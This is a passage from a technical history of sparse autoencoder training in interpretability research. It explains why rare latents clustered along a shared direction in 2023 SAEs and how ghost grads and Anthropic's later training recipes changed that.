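More than half of the SAE's capacity was going to these latents, so Nanda tried to get rid of them. He trained a new SAE and, at every step, forced its weights to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the average rare direction. In effect this deletes one dimension out of 2,048. For a unit vector *u* along the forbidden direction, removing it from a weight vector *w* means replacing *w* with

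$$w - (w\cdot u)\,u$$

No latent could then respond to anything along *u*. If some important but obscure signal in the model along that direction had caused the cluster, there should have been no cluster.

A cluster of rare latents still formed. Their encoder directions again had significant cosine similarities to each other, but around a new direction. Nanda did not give a figure for these similarities or report whether a second seed would produce the same new direction.

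This result is evidence against the idea that the direction represents one particular concept, because the cluster could form without it. It fits better with a training process that gathers the rare latents around whichever suitable direction is available. SAEs trained from different seeds could still share a direction if it suits the process best and both were free to use it. The activations would still determine which directions are suitable, but the language model need not use any of those directions.

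### A two-layer model

Nanda later reported in the comments that he had trained SAEs with the same settings on gelu-2l, a two-layer model. These had truly dead latents but fairly few ultralow-density ones. One of the SAEs, which he thought was the final-layer one, had no dead latents.

He had also trained the new SAEs on the MLP's output, whereas the original SAE had read the activations of the MLP's neurons. In gelu-1l, the MLP compresses 2,048 neuron activations into an output of 512 numbers. Three-quarters of the dimensions in the neuron activations therefore cannot affect anything the model does, but an SAE trained on the activations still has to use capacity to reconstruct those dimensions. He had already concluded that the output would be the better place to train, mainly because the SAE could be four times smaller.

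The cluster could have nearly disappeared because of the different model or the different activations. He did not try an SAE on the MLP output of gelu-1l, which would separate the two explanations. If "the same settings" included his random restarts, then random restarts alone do not produce a large cluster, which weakens his first guess about why 60% of his latents had ended up in one.

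## Late 2023 to February 2024: why the rare latents pointed the same way

Nanda's replication did not explain why thousands of latents did so little, or why their encoder directions agreed, even between random seeds. A reader offered an answer to both questions in the comments under *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. In February 2024, three Anthropic researchers gave a more specific answer, tracing the shared direction to particular neurons of the language model and to one detail of how the 2023 SAEs handled their input.

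### Latents that had nearly died

The commenter suspected that the rare latents were still in the process of dying. This fits Bricken and colleagues' report that longer training killed more of them. It also fits the strongly negative biases in Anthropic's plot, since training that pushes a latent towards never firing should produce such biases.

Dying is slow because a latent's weights change only when it fires. The closer a latent comes to silence, the fewer updates it receives, including the ones that are silencing it. A simple model gives a sense of the delay. Call the latent's output before the ReLU its pre-activation. Suppose that each firing lowers the pre-activation by a fixed amount, and that a thousand firings cut the latent's density *p* by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Then, after *t* tokens of training from a starting density *p*₀,

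$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{p^2}{1000}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{p_0} + \frac{t}{1000}$$

Once *t* is large, the density is about 1,000/*t*. It would be one in 800,000 after 800 million tokens and one in 8 million after 8 billion. The last figure is close to the left-hand peak of Anthropic's run A/16, but this is no evidence for the model, because replacing 1,000 with another value would change the figure. The more important result is that the density falls slowly, since each further unit to the left on the log axis takes ten times as much training. The commenter drew a similar conclusion without the formula. On this view, a density of 10⁻⁶ has no significance of its own, because it depends on when the researchers stopped training.

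For the shared direction, the commenter had a geometric explanation. Suppose a latent has nothing useful to add, so that the best it can do for the loss is to fire as seldom and as weakly as possible. Its ideal encoder direction is then

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot\bar{x} + b)\big]$$

where the average runs over the training data. In geometric terms, this is a flat boundary with all the data, or as much as possible, on its silent side. Every useless latent in an SAE trains on the same data, so if the bias *b* makes little difference, they should all move towards the same boundary.

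Several of Nanda's odd results follow from this. The texts that activate the shared direction have no common subject because training placed the boundary to reduce total firing, not to pick out any kind of text. Singular vectors miss the direction because they describe the spread of the data, while the ReLU makes the direction that training finds depend on where the data end. Forbidding the direction does not help because the data can have more than one such boundary. For example, if a neuron stays below 0.1 on almost every token, the boundary where its activation equals 0.1 has almost all the data on one side. Another neuron of the same kind supplies a second boundary at right angles to the first.

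The commenter also saw no reason for the decoder directions to agree. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty dominates the gradient on its encoder. The gradient on its decoder instead reduces the latent's interference with useful ones, and that depends on what the useful ones are doing.

When the commenter checked Nanda's weights, one prediction failed. The rare latents lacked the large negative biases that dying latents should have, so something else was keeping them inactive.

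Nanda found the argument fairly persuasive, especially the idea that firing as rarely as possible could lead many latents to the same direction. As a possible test, he thought the average gradient on the pre-activation, written as a direction in activation space, should match the shared direction if the hypothesis were right. He then doubted this, because lowering a latent's pre-activation from −4 to −5 makes no difference, so only the tokens on which it switches between firing and not firing should count.

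His doubt is about the hypothesis itself. A latent's average activation is exactly zero for any boundary that leaves all the data on the inactive side, and there are infinitely many such boundaries. A latent stops receiving gradients as soon as it reaches one of them, so latents that start from different random weights should stop at different boundaries. A shared pressure toward zero average activation is not enough to explain cosine similarities above 0.95. The latents must also have received similar updates along the way.

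The commenter expected useless latents to grow steadily rarer without settling at a stable rate, and suggested exempting a random subset from Nanda's restarts to watch this happen. But the densities rose near the end of Nanda's run, which the restart rule cannot explain. The commenter also allowed that the rare latents might be useful together in a way that ordinary latents are not. That seems unlikely, because the prediction score fell only one point when Nanda deleted the cluster.

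### Weight on quiet neurons

Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan wrote the February 2024 explanation as a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The team asked readers to treat the notes in that collection like preliminary results a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

A small number of neurons in an MLP, called quiet neurons below, are only weakly active on every kind of text. Templeton, Batson and Henighan reported that the rare latents put almost all of their encoder weight on these neurons. Almost every ordinary latent put similar weight on them, but the ordinary latents also had large weights on other neurons, where the rare ones had almost none.

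A small calculation shows why this is enough to make the rare latents look nearly identical and the ordinary ones varied. Suppose every latent's encoder vector contains the same quiet part, of length 1. If each ordinary latent also has a part of length 3, unrelated to that of any other latent, two ordinary latents have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the unrelated part of each rare latent has a length of only 1/3, two rare latents have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9, which is about what Nanda's figures imply for a typical pair. The shared part is the same size in both groups, but it makes up much less of an ordinary latent's vector.

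Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggested that the rare latents had never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fired, they thought, training pushed its activation down, shrinking its weights towards zero on all but the quiet neurons. They noted that this explains why the remaining weight sits on quiet neurons, but not why the latents' weights there all point the same way. To explain the shared direction, they turned to the pre-encoder bias, which subtracts the decoder bias from the SAE's input.

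### From a downward push to a shared direction

Their note describes the mechanism in words, but the equations of the 2023 SAE are enough to derive it. Take one latent with encoder weights *w*, encoder bias *b* and a decoder direction *d* of length one. Its pre-activation is *z* = *w*·*x̄* + *b*, and when *z* is positive the latent fires with activation *f* = *z*. Let *r* be the reconstruction error that would remain on a token if this latent stayed silent. By firing, the latent changes the loss by

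$$\lVert r - f d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 + \lambda f = f^2 - 2f\,(d\cdot r) + \lambda f$$

The derivative of this change with respect to *f* is

$$g = 2f - 2\,(d\cdot r) + \lambda$$

Firing lowers the loss only if *d*·*r* exceeds λ/2, which requires the decoder direction to point well enough along the missing part of the activation. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions usually has almost no overlap with that missing part, so *d*·*r* is small and is negative about as often as positive. *g* is therefore positive on average, and gradient descent lowers the latent's activation. Templeton, Batson and Henighan blamed the L1 penalty, which supplies the λ. The 2*f* term also lowers the activation, because a useless latent adds an error of its own.

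To lower the activation, gradient descent changes everything that feeds into *z*. With a step size η, the updates are

$$b \leftarrow b - \eta g, \qquad w_n \leftarrow w_n - \eta g\,\bar{x}_n$$

for each neuron *n*. The bias always falls. What happens to the weight *w*ₙ depends on the input *x̄*ₙ, which is the neuron's activation minus its entry in the decoder bias. Call that entry *c*ₙ. A quiet neuron has an activation near zero on every token, so the encoder receives about −*c*ₙ from it every time. Its update becomes

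$$w_n \leftarrow w_n + \eta g\, c_n$$

Each step that lowers the encoder bias therefore also moves this weight towards the sign of the decoder bias. The neuron contributes *w*ₙ times −*c*ₙ to *z*, so the step changes its contribution by −η*gc*ₙ². This change is negative whatever the sign of *c*ₙ, so the weights on quiet neurons act as an extra negative bias.

Suppose two quiet neurons have decoder bias entries of 0.5 and 0.2, and η*g* is 0.01. One firing lowers the encoder bias by 0.01 and raises the weights on the two neurons by 0.005 and 0.002. The higher weights lower the pre-activation on a typical token by a further 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0029. After 100 such firings the weights have gained 0.5 and 0.2, the same proportions as the decoder bias entries. Every other useless latent in the SAE gains weight in these proportions, because all latents share one decoder bias. Their random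 starting weights differ, but the common gain soon becomes larger than those differences.

Busy neurons behave differently, because their input to the encoder changes from token to token. A latent with a positive weight on a busy neuron fires mostly when that neuron is more active than usual, and the update then lowers the weight towards zero. If the weight is negative, the latent fires mostly when the neuron is less active than usual, and the update raises the weight towards zero. Once the weight reaches zero, the neuron no longer affects when the latent fires, and the updates roughly cancel, provided that the decoder bias is near the neuron's average activation.

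Bricken and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. If both quiet weights in the example move by 0.01 along with the bias, the pre-activation falls by a further 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.007, instead of 0.0029 with plain gradient steps. The difference is much larger when there are many quiet neurons with small offsets. With 100 of them and a decoder bias of 0.05 on each, plain steps would lower the pre-activation by 0.0025, a quarter of the fall in the bias, while Adam's equal steps would lower it by 0.05, five times that fall. Adam also changes the shared direction, because the weights follow the signs of the decoder bias more than its sizes.

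Equal steps also help the quiet neurons stand out. The push on a quiet neuron always has the same sign, so 100 steps add up to a net movement of 100 steps. If a neuron's activation is above the decoder bias on half of the tokens and below it on the rest, the steps mostly cancel, and 100 of them typically leave a net movement of about ten.

The argument requires the decoder bias to differ from the quiet neurons' usual activation. If the two matched, *x̄*ₙ would be zero and there would be nothing to accumulate. They should have nearly matched at initialization, because Bricken and colleagues started the decoder bias at the geometric median of the data, which should be near zero for a neuron that is nearly always near zero. Training must then have moved the bias. Templeton, Batson and Henighan stated that the encoder's input from each quiet neuron had a consistent nonzero value, but they did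 not give its size. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) showed in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that constant inputs also matter in more recent SAEs, where a mean offset in the activations adds a constant shift that determines which latents can fire.

### Checking the explanations against the replication

The dying-latent hypothesis lacked a push that is the same for every useless latent, and the quiet neurons provide one. They also explain which boundary the latents move towards. A quiet neuron's activation almost never rises far above zero, so a boundary slightly above zero on its axis has nearly all the data on one side. The two explanations complement each other, and Nanda's measurements test both at once.

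The decoders scatter because training barely moves them from their random starting directions. The gradient on a latent's decoder direction is −2*f* times the remaining reconstruction error, so it shrinks with the activation. The gradient on its encoder bias does not, because *g* contains the constant λ. A latent that fires weakly therefore loses its activation much faster than its decoder can turn towards a useful direction. Adam weakens this argument by enlarging small steps. If thousands of rare latents fire on the same token, their decoder gradients also depend on the same error, so a slight alignment should build up. Nanda found that one direction explained very little of the variation among the decoders, which limits how much alignment could have occurred.

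The lack of strongly negative biases in Nanda's rare latents is no longer evidence against the dying-latent hypothesis. If weights on quiet neurons can lower the pre-activation several times as fast as the bias does, a latent can nearly stop firing while its bias stays ordinary. Anthropic's rare latents did have strongly negative biases, so the relative effects of the weights and the bias must have differed between the two SAEs. Nanda's model had four times as many neurons, and perhaps many more quiet ones, but neither he nor the Anthropic researchers counted them.

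Nanda's search for a meaning would have missed a direction of this kind. He compared the shared direction with the average activation, which is large on busy neurons and tiny on quiet ones, while the shared direction is the reverse. Suppose four neurons have average activations of 1, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, and the rare latents' encoder weights on them are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.2. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.017, even though the shared direction follows simply from which neurons are quiet. Comparisons with singular vectors and with the overall size of an activation would also miss it, because singular vectors follow the neurons that vary most and the size depends mainly on busy neurons.

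The texts that activate the rare latents also fit this explanation. A latent with all of its weight on quiet neurons fires only when some of those neurons are unusually active. A token that activates several of them at once will activate thousands of rare latents together, as Nanda saw on one token. Since these neurons rarely do much, there is no reason to expect the token's subject to explain why the latents fire, or to expect the activation to survive small edits to the text.

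Nanda found that his shared direction was spread over many neurons, which fits less well with the small number of quiet neurons that Templeton, Batson and Henighan described. Both can be true if "small" means a hundred or two out of 2,048, but their note gives no count.

The orthogonality experiment is harder to explain. When Nanda prevented his SAE's weights from pointing along the shared direction, the rare latents gathered around a new one. The commenter's hypothesis allows for this easily, since each quiet neuron provides its own boundary. But under the February explanation, the pushes on quiet neurons all run along one vector, set by the decoder bias, so forbidding exactly that vector would remove them. The experiment probably did not forbid exactly that vector, because Nanda took the direction from one SAE and applied the rule to a new one. If the new SAE's own direction had a similarity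 of 0.96 to the forbidden one, as the directions from his two seeds had to each other, 28% of its length would lie outside the forbidden direction. The leftover push would be weaker, but still the same for all the useless latents, and could gather them around a new direction. Templeton, Batson and Henighan did not discuss this experiment, so this is only a plausible extension of their explanation.

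Neither explanation accounts for the late rise in density. One possible cause is a change in the decoder bias. Because the rare latents share an encoder direction, moving the decoder bias along that direction raises or lowers all of their pre-activations together, which would make the whole cluster drift. Nanda did not report how the decoder bias moved during training. His bug in the decoder lengths is another possible cause.

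Another reader asked whether the cluster would survive an extra penalty on the encoder weights, and Nanda had not checked. If the February explanation is right, it should not, at least in the same form. A weight penalty acts on every latent at every step, and a latent that almost never fires gets almost no other gradient to oppose it, so its encoder weights should shrink towards zero. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's designs, most latents collapsed under a weight penalty, which looks like the same process.

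### Why agreement between seeds does not make a concept

Nanda thought the direction was a property of the language model mainly because it matched between seeds, but this shows only that the direction wasn't an accident of one SAE's starting weights. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same recipe will match in anything that the activations and recipe determine. For example, two seeds should learn nearly the same decoder bias, because it sits near the middle of the same data, but nobody would take that vector for a concept the model uses. If the shared direction follows from the decoder bias on quiet neurons, it should also reappear with every seed.

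If each SAE's average direction consists of a part common to both SAEs and an unrelated part, a similarity of 0.96 means that the unrelated part is about a fifth as long as the common one. The latents' random starting weights cannot account for the unrelated part, because averaging over some 9,800 latents shrinks them about a hundredfold. The two SAEs must therefore have differed slightly in something that all the rare latents within each SAE shared. A small difference in the learned decoder bias would be enough.

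Agreement between seeds is therefore a poor test of whether a latent is meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found latents with a clear meaning that had no match in other SAEs, and the rare cluster shows that latents can match almost perfectly across seeds without meaning anything. A more informative test would be to shuffle each neuron's activations across tokens, independently of the other neurons. This would preserve each neuron's average, so the quiet neurons would stay quiet, but it would destroy any concept that the model stores as a combination of neurons. If an SAE trained on the shuffled activations still grew a cluster around the same direction, no such concept could be responsible.

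Nanda was right, in a weaker sense, that the direction depends on the language model, because the model determines which neurons are quiet. But the mechanism works even if later parts of the model don't use that direction.

### Two causes, and little published evidence

The February explanation gives one cause for the rare latents' existence and another for their alignment. The latents existed because the L1 penalty silenced them before their decoders learned anything useful, a problem Templeton, Batson and Henighan called a constant struggle in training SAEs. They aligned because the pre-encoder bias gave them all the same constant input from quiet neurons. Either could occur without the other. An SAE can lose most of its latents without their encoder directions agreeing, and ordinary latents also receive the constant input, yet their directions differ widely.

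Outside evidence for the role of the L1 penalty is fairly good. Almost every latent in Nanda's early attempts died when he set the penalty too high. The condition that *d*·*r* must exceed λ/2 may also help explain why the problem was worst in Anthropic's widest SAEs. The latents that learn early reduce the error, which leaves less for the remaining latents to reduce, and a wide SAE has many more remaining latents.

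There is much less evidence for the alignment claim. Templeton, Batson and Henighan said they had confirmed some implications on larger models, but they did not name the models or say which implications they had tested. They gave no figure for the share of encoder weight on quiet neurons or for the size of the decoder bias on those neurons. They also did not say whether they had examined the SAEs Nanda had released, although anyone could have checked the quiet-neuron claim on those weights. Nanda did not say whether the few rare latents in his later SAEs on MLP outputs shared a direction. That would have been a useful comparison, because an MLP output mixes many neurons and need not have entries that stay near zero.

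A new training run without the pre-encoder bias, which Anthropic later dropped, would also test these equations. A quiet neuron's input to the encoder would be near zero, so its weight would hardly change. In a ReLU model, the remaining inputs are never negative, so each downward push would lower the weights on whichever neurons were active. A useless latent would drift towards the opposite of the average activation, and if all its weights and its bias became negative, it could never fire again. The ultralow-density cluster should then lose its shared direction on the quiet neurons, and many of its latents should die instead of continuing to fire once in ten million tokens.

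## From 2024: how Anthropic changed its training

While some Anthropic researchers were working out why the rare latents pointed the same way, others were changing how the team trained its SAEs. They wanted wide SAEs in which most latents were useful. Other changes made some of their fixes unnecessary after only two months.

### Ghost grads

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic reported that the share of dead latents grew with the size of the SAE. In very large SAEs, more than half of the latents could easily be dead, even with resampling. A dead latent gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so Jermyn and Templeton added a term, called ghost grads, to supply one.

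The training code counts a latent as dead once it has not fired for 2 million tokens. At each step, it runs the SAE as usual and computes the error *r* = *x* − *x̂*. It then runs the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential so that each of them produces some output. If dead latent *i* has pre-activation *z*ᵢ and decoder direction *d*ᵢ, their combined output is

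$$h = \sum_{i\ \mathrm{dead}} e^{z_i}\, d_i$$

The code scales *h* by a factor *s* to make it half as long as *r*, and measures how much of the error would remain if this output were added to the reconstruction. It multiplies the result by a factor *c* that makes it as large as the ordinary reconstruction error, and adds it to the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{ghost}} = c\,\lVert r - s h\rVert^2, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert r - s h\rVert^2}$$

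Training treats *s* and *c* as constants. The value of the term always equals the reconstruction error, so only its gradient matters. For a dead latent's pre-activation, this is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{ghost}}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,c\,s\,e^{z_i}\; d_i\cdot(r - s h)$$

Gradient descent therefore raises *z*ᵢ if the decoder direction points along the missing part of the activation, and lowers it if not. It also turns the decoder direction towards the missing part. Because of the factor *e*^*z*ᵢ, the latents closest to firing get the largest push.

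Jermyn and Templeton chose the exponential because it is always positive and always rises with the pre-activation. Dead latents can then increase their output only by raising their pre-activations, which brings them closer to firing. They kept the output shorter than the error to leave it room to grow, so that the gradient would usually point upwards. By the formula, though, the total push on the dead latents is upward only when *h* is within 60 degrees of *r*. If the latents' decoder directions are scattered, *h* will not start that close to *r*, so the decoders probably have to turn first.

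Ghost grads act on latents that haven't fired for 2 million tokens, whereas resampling required about 102 million. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ almost never goes 102 million tokens without firing, but its chance of going 2 million is *e*⁻⁰·², or 82%, so ghost grads would act on it at most training steps. A latent at 10⁻⁶ would count as dead about 14% of the time, and one at 10⁻⁵ practically never. The method could therefore reach latents like those in the left-hand peak of run A/16, but not those that fire more often in Nanda's finished SAE.

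SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead latents and often none. They performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of living latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but a smaller SAE with ghost grads often took less compute to train than a larger one half of whose latents were dead.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan had less success with ghost grads, as he reported in April 2024 in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. At a given L0, replacing activations with reconstructions from ghost-grads SAEs usually hurt the language model more than using reconstructions from resampled SAEs. He identified the scaling of the ghost term as a likely cause. The dead latents share an output of fixed length, so a single dead latent can get an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if there were thousands.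 When he multiplied the ghost term by the fraction of latents that were dead, the method did about as well as resampling, on models from gelu-1l up to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

His training runs also broke down occasionally, when a latent that counted as dead fired strongly. A pre-activation of 10 becomes about 22,000 after the exponential. Rare latents are most likely to cause this, because they can go long enough without firing to count as dead, then fire again. He capped the exponential at one, and the breakdowns stopped.

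### A bug that helped

In February, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported a bug in the team's ghost grads code. At the start of training, the code marked every latent as dead, so the ghost term acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, even with the ghost term left out of the comparison.

Rajamanoharan's tests at Google DeepMind suggest why. With the original scaling, his SAEs kept improving as he lengthened this initial stretch from zero to 100,000 steps, but the length made little difference with his corrected scaling. He conjectured that marking every latent as dead had shrunk the update each one received, which would partly compensate for the faulty scaling.

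Conerly also reported that ghost grads had greatly improved SAEs on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones, and that the team did not have a good understanding of when or why they helped.

### The February list and its reversal in March

In February, Anthropic also published a list of changes that had improved its SAEs. They included dropping the pre-encoder bias, letting decoder vectors be shorter than length one, setting the Adam optimiser's beta1 parameter to zero, and pruning (removing) unwanted latents. Rajamanoharan at Google DeepMind tested three of these and adopted only the beta1 setting.

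Beta1 controls how much of each weight update comes from past gradients. At 0.99, Adam moves along an average of roughly the last hundred gradients. If training has been steadily pushing a latent to fire less, the latent's gradient becomes zero when it stops firing, but the average takes a long time to fade. The latent therefore moves up to another 99 steps' worth in the same direction. With beta1 at zero, the latent stops moving as soon as it stops firing, and is still close enough to the data that a small change elsewhere in the SAE might make it fire again. Rajamanoharan found that zero usually gave better SAEs than 0.99 and never gave worse ones.

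Dropping the pre-encoder bias made his SAEs slightly worse when beta1 was 0.99 and made little difference when beta1 was 0, so he kept the bias. He measured how well the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions at a given L0. That measure would hardly change if the rare latents stopped sharing a direction.

The length of a latent's decoder vector is one way to tell useful latents from useless ones. Because a longer decoder vector lowers the L1 penalty, a useful latent's decoder should grow to the maximum length of one, while nothing pushes a useless latent's to grow. When Rajamanoharan added a small weight decay, which shrinks weights, the lengths fell into two groups, with one group near the maximum and the other lower. The groups roughly matched other signs of usefulness, such as how much the reconstruction worsened when he removed a latent. The lengths gave another way to see two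 kinds of latent in one SAE, although he did not compare the groups with the clusters in a density histogram. The change did not improve the SAEs' performance.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, applied most of the listed changes to SAEs for GPT-2. They set beta1 to zero, dropped the pre-encoder bias, limited decoder lengths to one and used ghost grads. After training, they pruned latents by decoder length, activation and firing rate, then fine-tuned the rest. Pruning by firing rate removes an ultralow-density cluster from the histogram but doesn't prevent it from forming.

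In March, Anthropic withdrew part of its advice. After its researchers fixed bugs and made other changes that lowered the training loss, several earlier measures, including ghost grads, the beta1 setting and pruning, no longer brought meaningful gains. The researchers still thought these measures had improved the older training process. Whether a fix helps therefore depends on the rest of the set-up, so it is hard to credit any single change with removing the cluster.

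### The April recipe

In April, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published the recipe that had replaced the earlier measures. Let *W*_d,i be the decoder vector of latent *i*, which can now have any length:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2$$

The encoder takes *x* as input without subtracting the decoder bias. If the February explanation is right, this should stop the useless latents from sharing a direction on the quiet neurons but do little to make them useful.

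The researchers considered the most important change since 2023 to be letting decoder vectors vary in length and weighting the penalty by that length. The weighting guards against long decoder vectors with tiny activations, as the fixed length had done in 2023. Firing still lowers the loss only if *u*·*r* exceeds λ/2, where *u* is the decoder direction scaled to length one. Conerly and colleagues suggest starting decoder vectors at a length of about 0.1. Adam moves each entry of a vector by roughly the same amount whatever the vector's length, so a vector of length 0.1 turns about ten times as far in one step as a vector of length one. A new latent therefore has a better chance of reaching a useful direction before training stops it from firing, whereas the rare latents of 2023 seem to have kept their random starting directions.

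Each latent's encoder vector also starts as a copy of its decoder vector, so the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix. At first, the SAE reconstructs almost nothing, so the error *r* is nearly the whole activation *x*. When a latent fires because *x* points along its encoder vector, its output also points along *r*. The copying removes the mismatch between encoder and decoder vectors seen in the rare latents, as resampling had done for revived ones.

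The L1 penalty's coefficient λ starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps in a typical run of 200,000. A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a new latent. Anthropic's researchers scale the activations so that their overlap *u*·*x* with a random direction *u* is typically about 1 in size. At the recommended λ of 5, a latent with that direction lowers the loss only on tokens where the overlap exceeds 2.5, which is about 0.6% of tokens if the overlaps follow a bell curve around zero. After 1,000 steps, λ is only 0.5, and the latent lowers the loss on about 40% of tokens, so it has time to learn a better direction. The slow rise therefore addresses the cause that Templeton, Batson and Henighan gave for the rare latents, which was that the L1 penalty silences latents before they become useful.

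With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead (silent for 10 million samples) at the end of training, so the researchers stopped using resampling and ghost grads. They also set beta1 back to 0.9. At the suggested batch size of 4,096, a run uses about 820 million activations, a tenth of what Anthropic's 2023 SAEs trained on. An SAE with 131,072 latents on a one-layer model's MLP had an L0 of 39 and preserved 96% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. The researchers trained SAEs with several million latents without trouble, whereas their 2023 set-up had often produced a higher loss, many dead latents or "many nearly identical features" at large widths.

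### What became of the cluster

The remark about nearly identical latents is the closest Anthropic came to mentioning the cluster in April. It could refer to rare latents that share an encoder direction, or to latents with nearly the same encoder and decoder, which the 2023 cluster did not contain. The researchers published no density histogram with the recipe and did not say whether the low-density mode had disappeared. They said they aimed to lower the loss, but acknowledged that the loss was not what they ultimately cared about.

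The share of dead latents puts some limit on how many very rare latents the SAE could contain. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ has a 37% chance of never firing in 10 million samples. If fewer than 1% of latents never fired, latents that rare could make up at most about 3% of the SAE. This rules out a large group like the left-hand peak of A/16, but not one at 10⁻⁶, where a latent would fire about ten times in the same sample. Nanda's cluster fired even more often, so a cluster like it isn't ruled out either.

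The April recipe kept the share of dead latents low only in smaller SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used the recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. About 2% of latents were dead in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million. The largest SAE still had the most living latents, about 12 million. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

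Some latents counted as dead may instead fire extremely rarely. *SynthSAEBench* reports that dead latents in its SAEs still fired occasionally, even with an extra loss term meant to revive them. It attributes this to the SAEs having settled into poor solutions. With a large enough sample, such latents would show up in the ultralow-density cluster.

Conerly and colleagues wrote that they had not tested every decision in the recipe separately, and nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of any one change on the cluster. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used only some of the changes. Its SAEs kept the pre-encoder bias and the fixed decoder length during training, but they started with the decoder copied into the encoder, and their sparsity penalty rose slowly over 10,000 steps. In a comment on SAE training, Rajamanoharan wrote that one newer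 loss was not a clear improvement over the L1 loss when both SAEs used that initialisation and a rising penalty. That suggests these two changes account for much of the improvement, at least on the usual measures of quality.

Later SAEs still lose most of their latents under some conditions. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose latents respond to the direction of an activation and largely ignore its length. Without the extra loss for dead latents, ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had 54% to 69% of their latents dead after 50 million tokens. The direction-based SAEs had at most 0.1% dead on that model, but between 28% and 72% on the larger Qwen3-8B. With the extra loss, both designs had almost no dead latents in the main experiments. That loss comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and serves the same purpose as ghost grads, which Anthropic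 had dropped.

### A penalty that scored better and read worse

Another Anthropic experiment from early 2024 caused trouble at the opposite end of the histogram. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. For a latent that fires, the loss is lowest when its activation is *d*·*r* − λ/2, so it always falls short of the best reconstruction by λ/2. To correct this, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried a penalty that levels off:

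$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

Near zero, the penalty pushes activations down with strength *A*, just like an L1 penalty. The push almost disappears for large activations, falling to 1% of *A* when *Bf* is 3, so a latent that fires strongly can keep its full activation.

At a given L0, the SAEs trained this way preserved more of the language model's performance, often much more, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to latents that fired too often, the most frequent on more than 10% of tokens. They varied *A* and *B* over a wide range and tried small changes to the SAE, but could not eliminate the frequent latents.

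One possible explanation was that L1 keeps latents rare by also penalising their strong activations. In its simplest form, this implies that a strong enough tanh penalty should eliminate the frequent latents too, but it did not, and the researchers put the method aside. They could not have detected the problem from L0, because a few very frequent latents can give the same average as many rare ones. A density histogram distinguishes the two cases.

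### January 2025

In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a new recipe that brought back the tanh penalty and combined it with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. They did not say whether the frequent latents had returned. The sparsity penalty now rose from zero throughout training, instead of during the first 5%.

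Much of Anthropic's advice on dead latents concerns the start of training. The researchers use some of the data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/*m* of tokens, where *m* is the number of latents. In an SAE with a million latents, each one starts by firing on 1% of tokens, and about 10,000 fire on a typical token. The researchers thought this was important for avoiding dead latents. Each latent fires on many tokens at first and on fewer as the sparsity penalty rises, so it has time to learn a useful direction before it has to be sparse.

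Conerly and colleagues also added a small penalty, the pre-act loss, for each token on which a latent stays below its threshold. The penalty is proportional to how far below the threshold the latent is, so training pushes the latent up toward it. They found this extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, although they had not extensively tested the parts of the recipe separately. The pre-act loss gives silent latents the gradient they lacked in 2023, without the second pass through the SAE that ghost grads required.

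Because this penalty applies on almost every token, its coefficient has to be tiny, and Anthropic used 3 × 10⁻⁶. Between two firings, a latent with a density of 10⁻³ gets about a thousand of these pushes, which add up to 0.003 times the length of its decoder vector. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ gets ten million, which add up to 30 times that length. The pressure to fire more often is therefore negligible for ordinary latents and strong for latents as rare as those in the left-hand peak of A/16.

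## 2024: density histograms from other groups

Anthropic published no density histogram with its April 2024 recipe, so the evidence on whether the ultralow-density cluster persisted comes mostly from other people's SAEs. In February, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 small, with a histogram for every layer. In June, OpenAI researchers described the densities of their much larger SAEs. Neither reported a separate group of very rare latents, but Hugo Fry, who trained an SAE on an image model with nearly the same settings as Bloom, found that most of his latents were in such a group.

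### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

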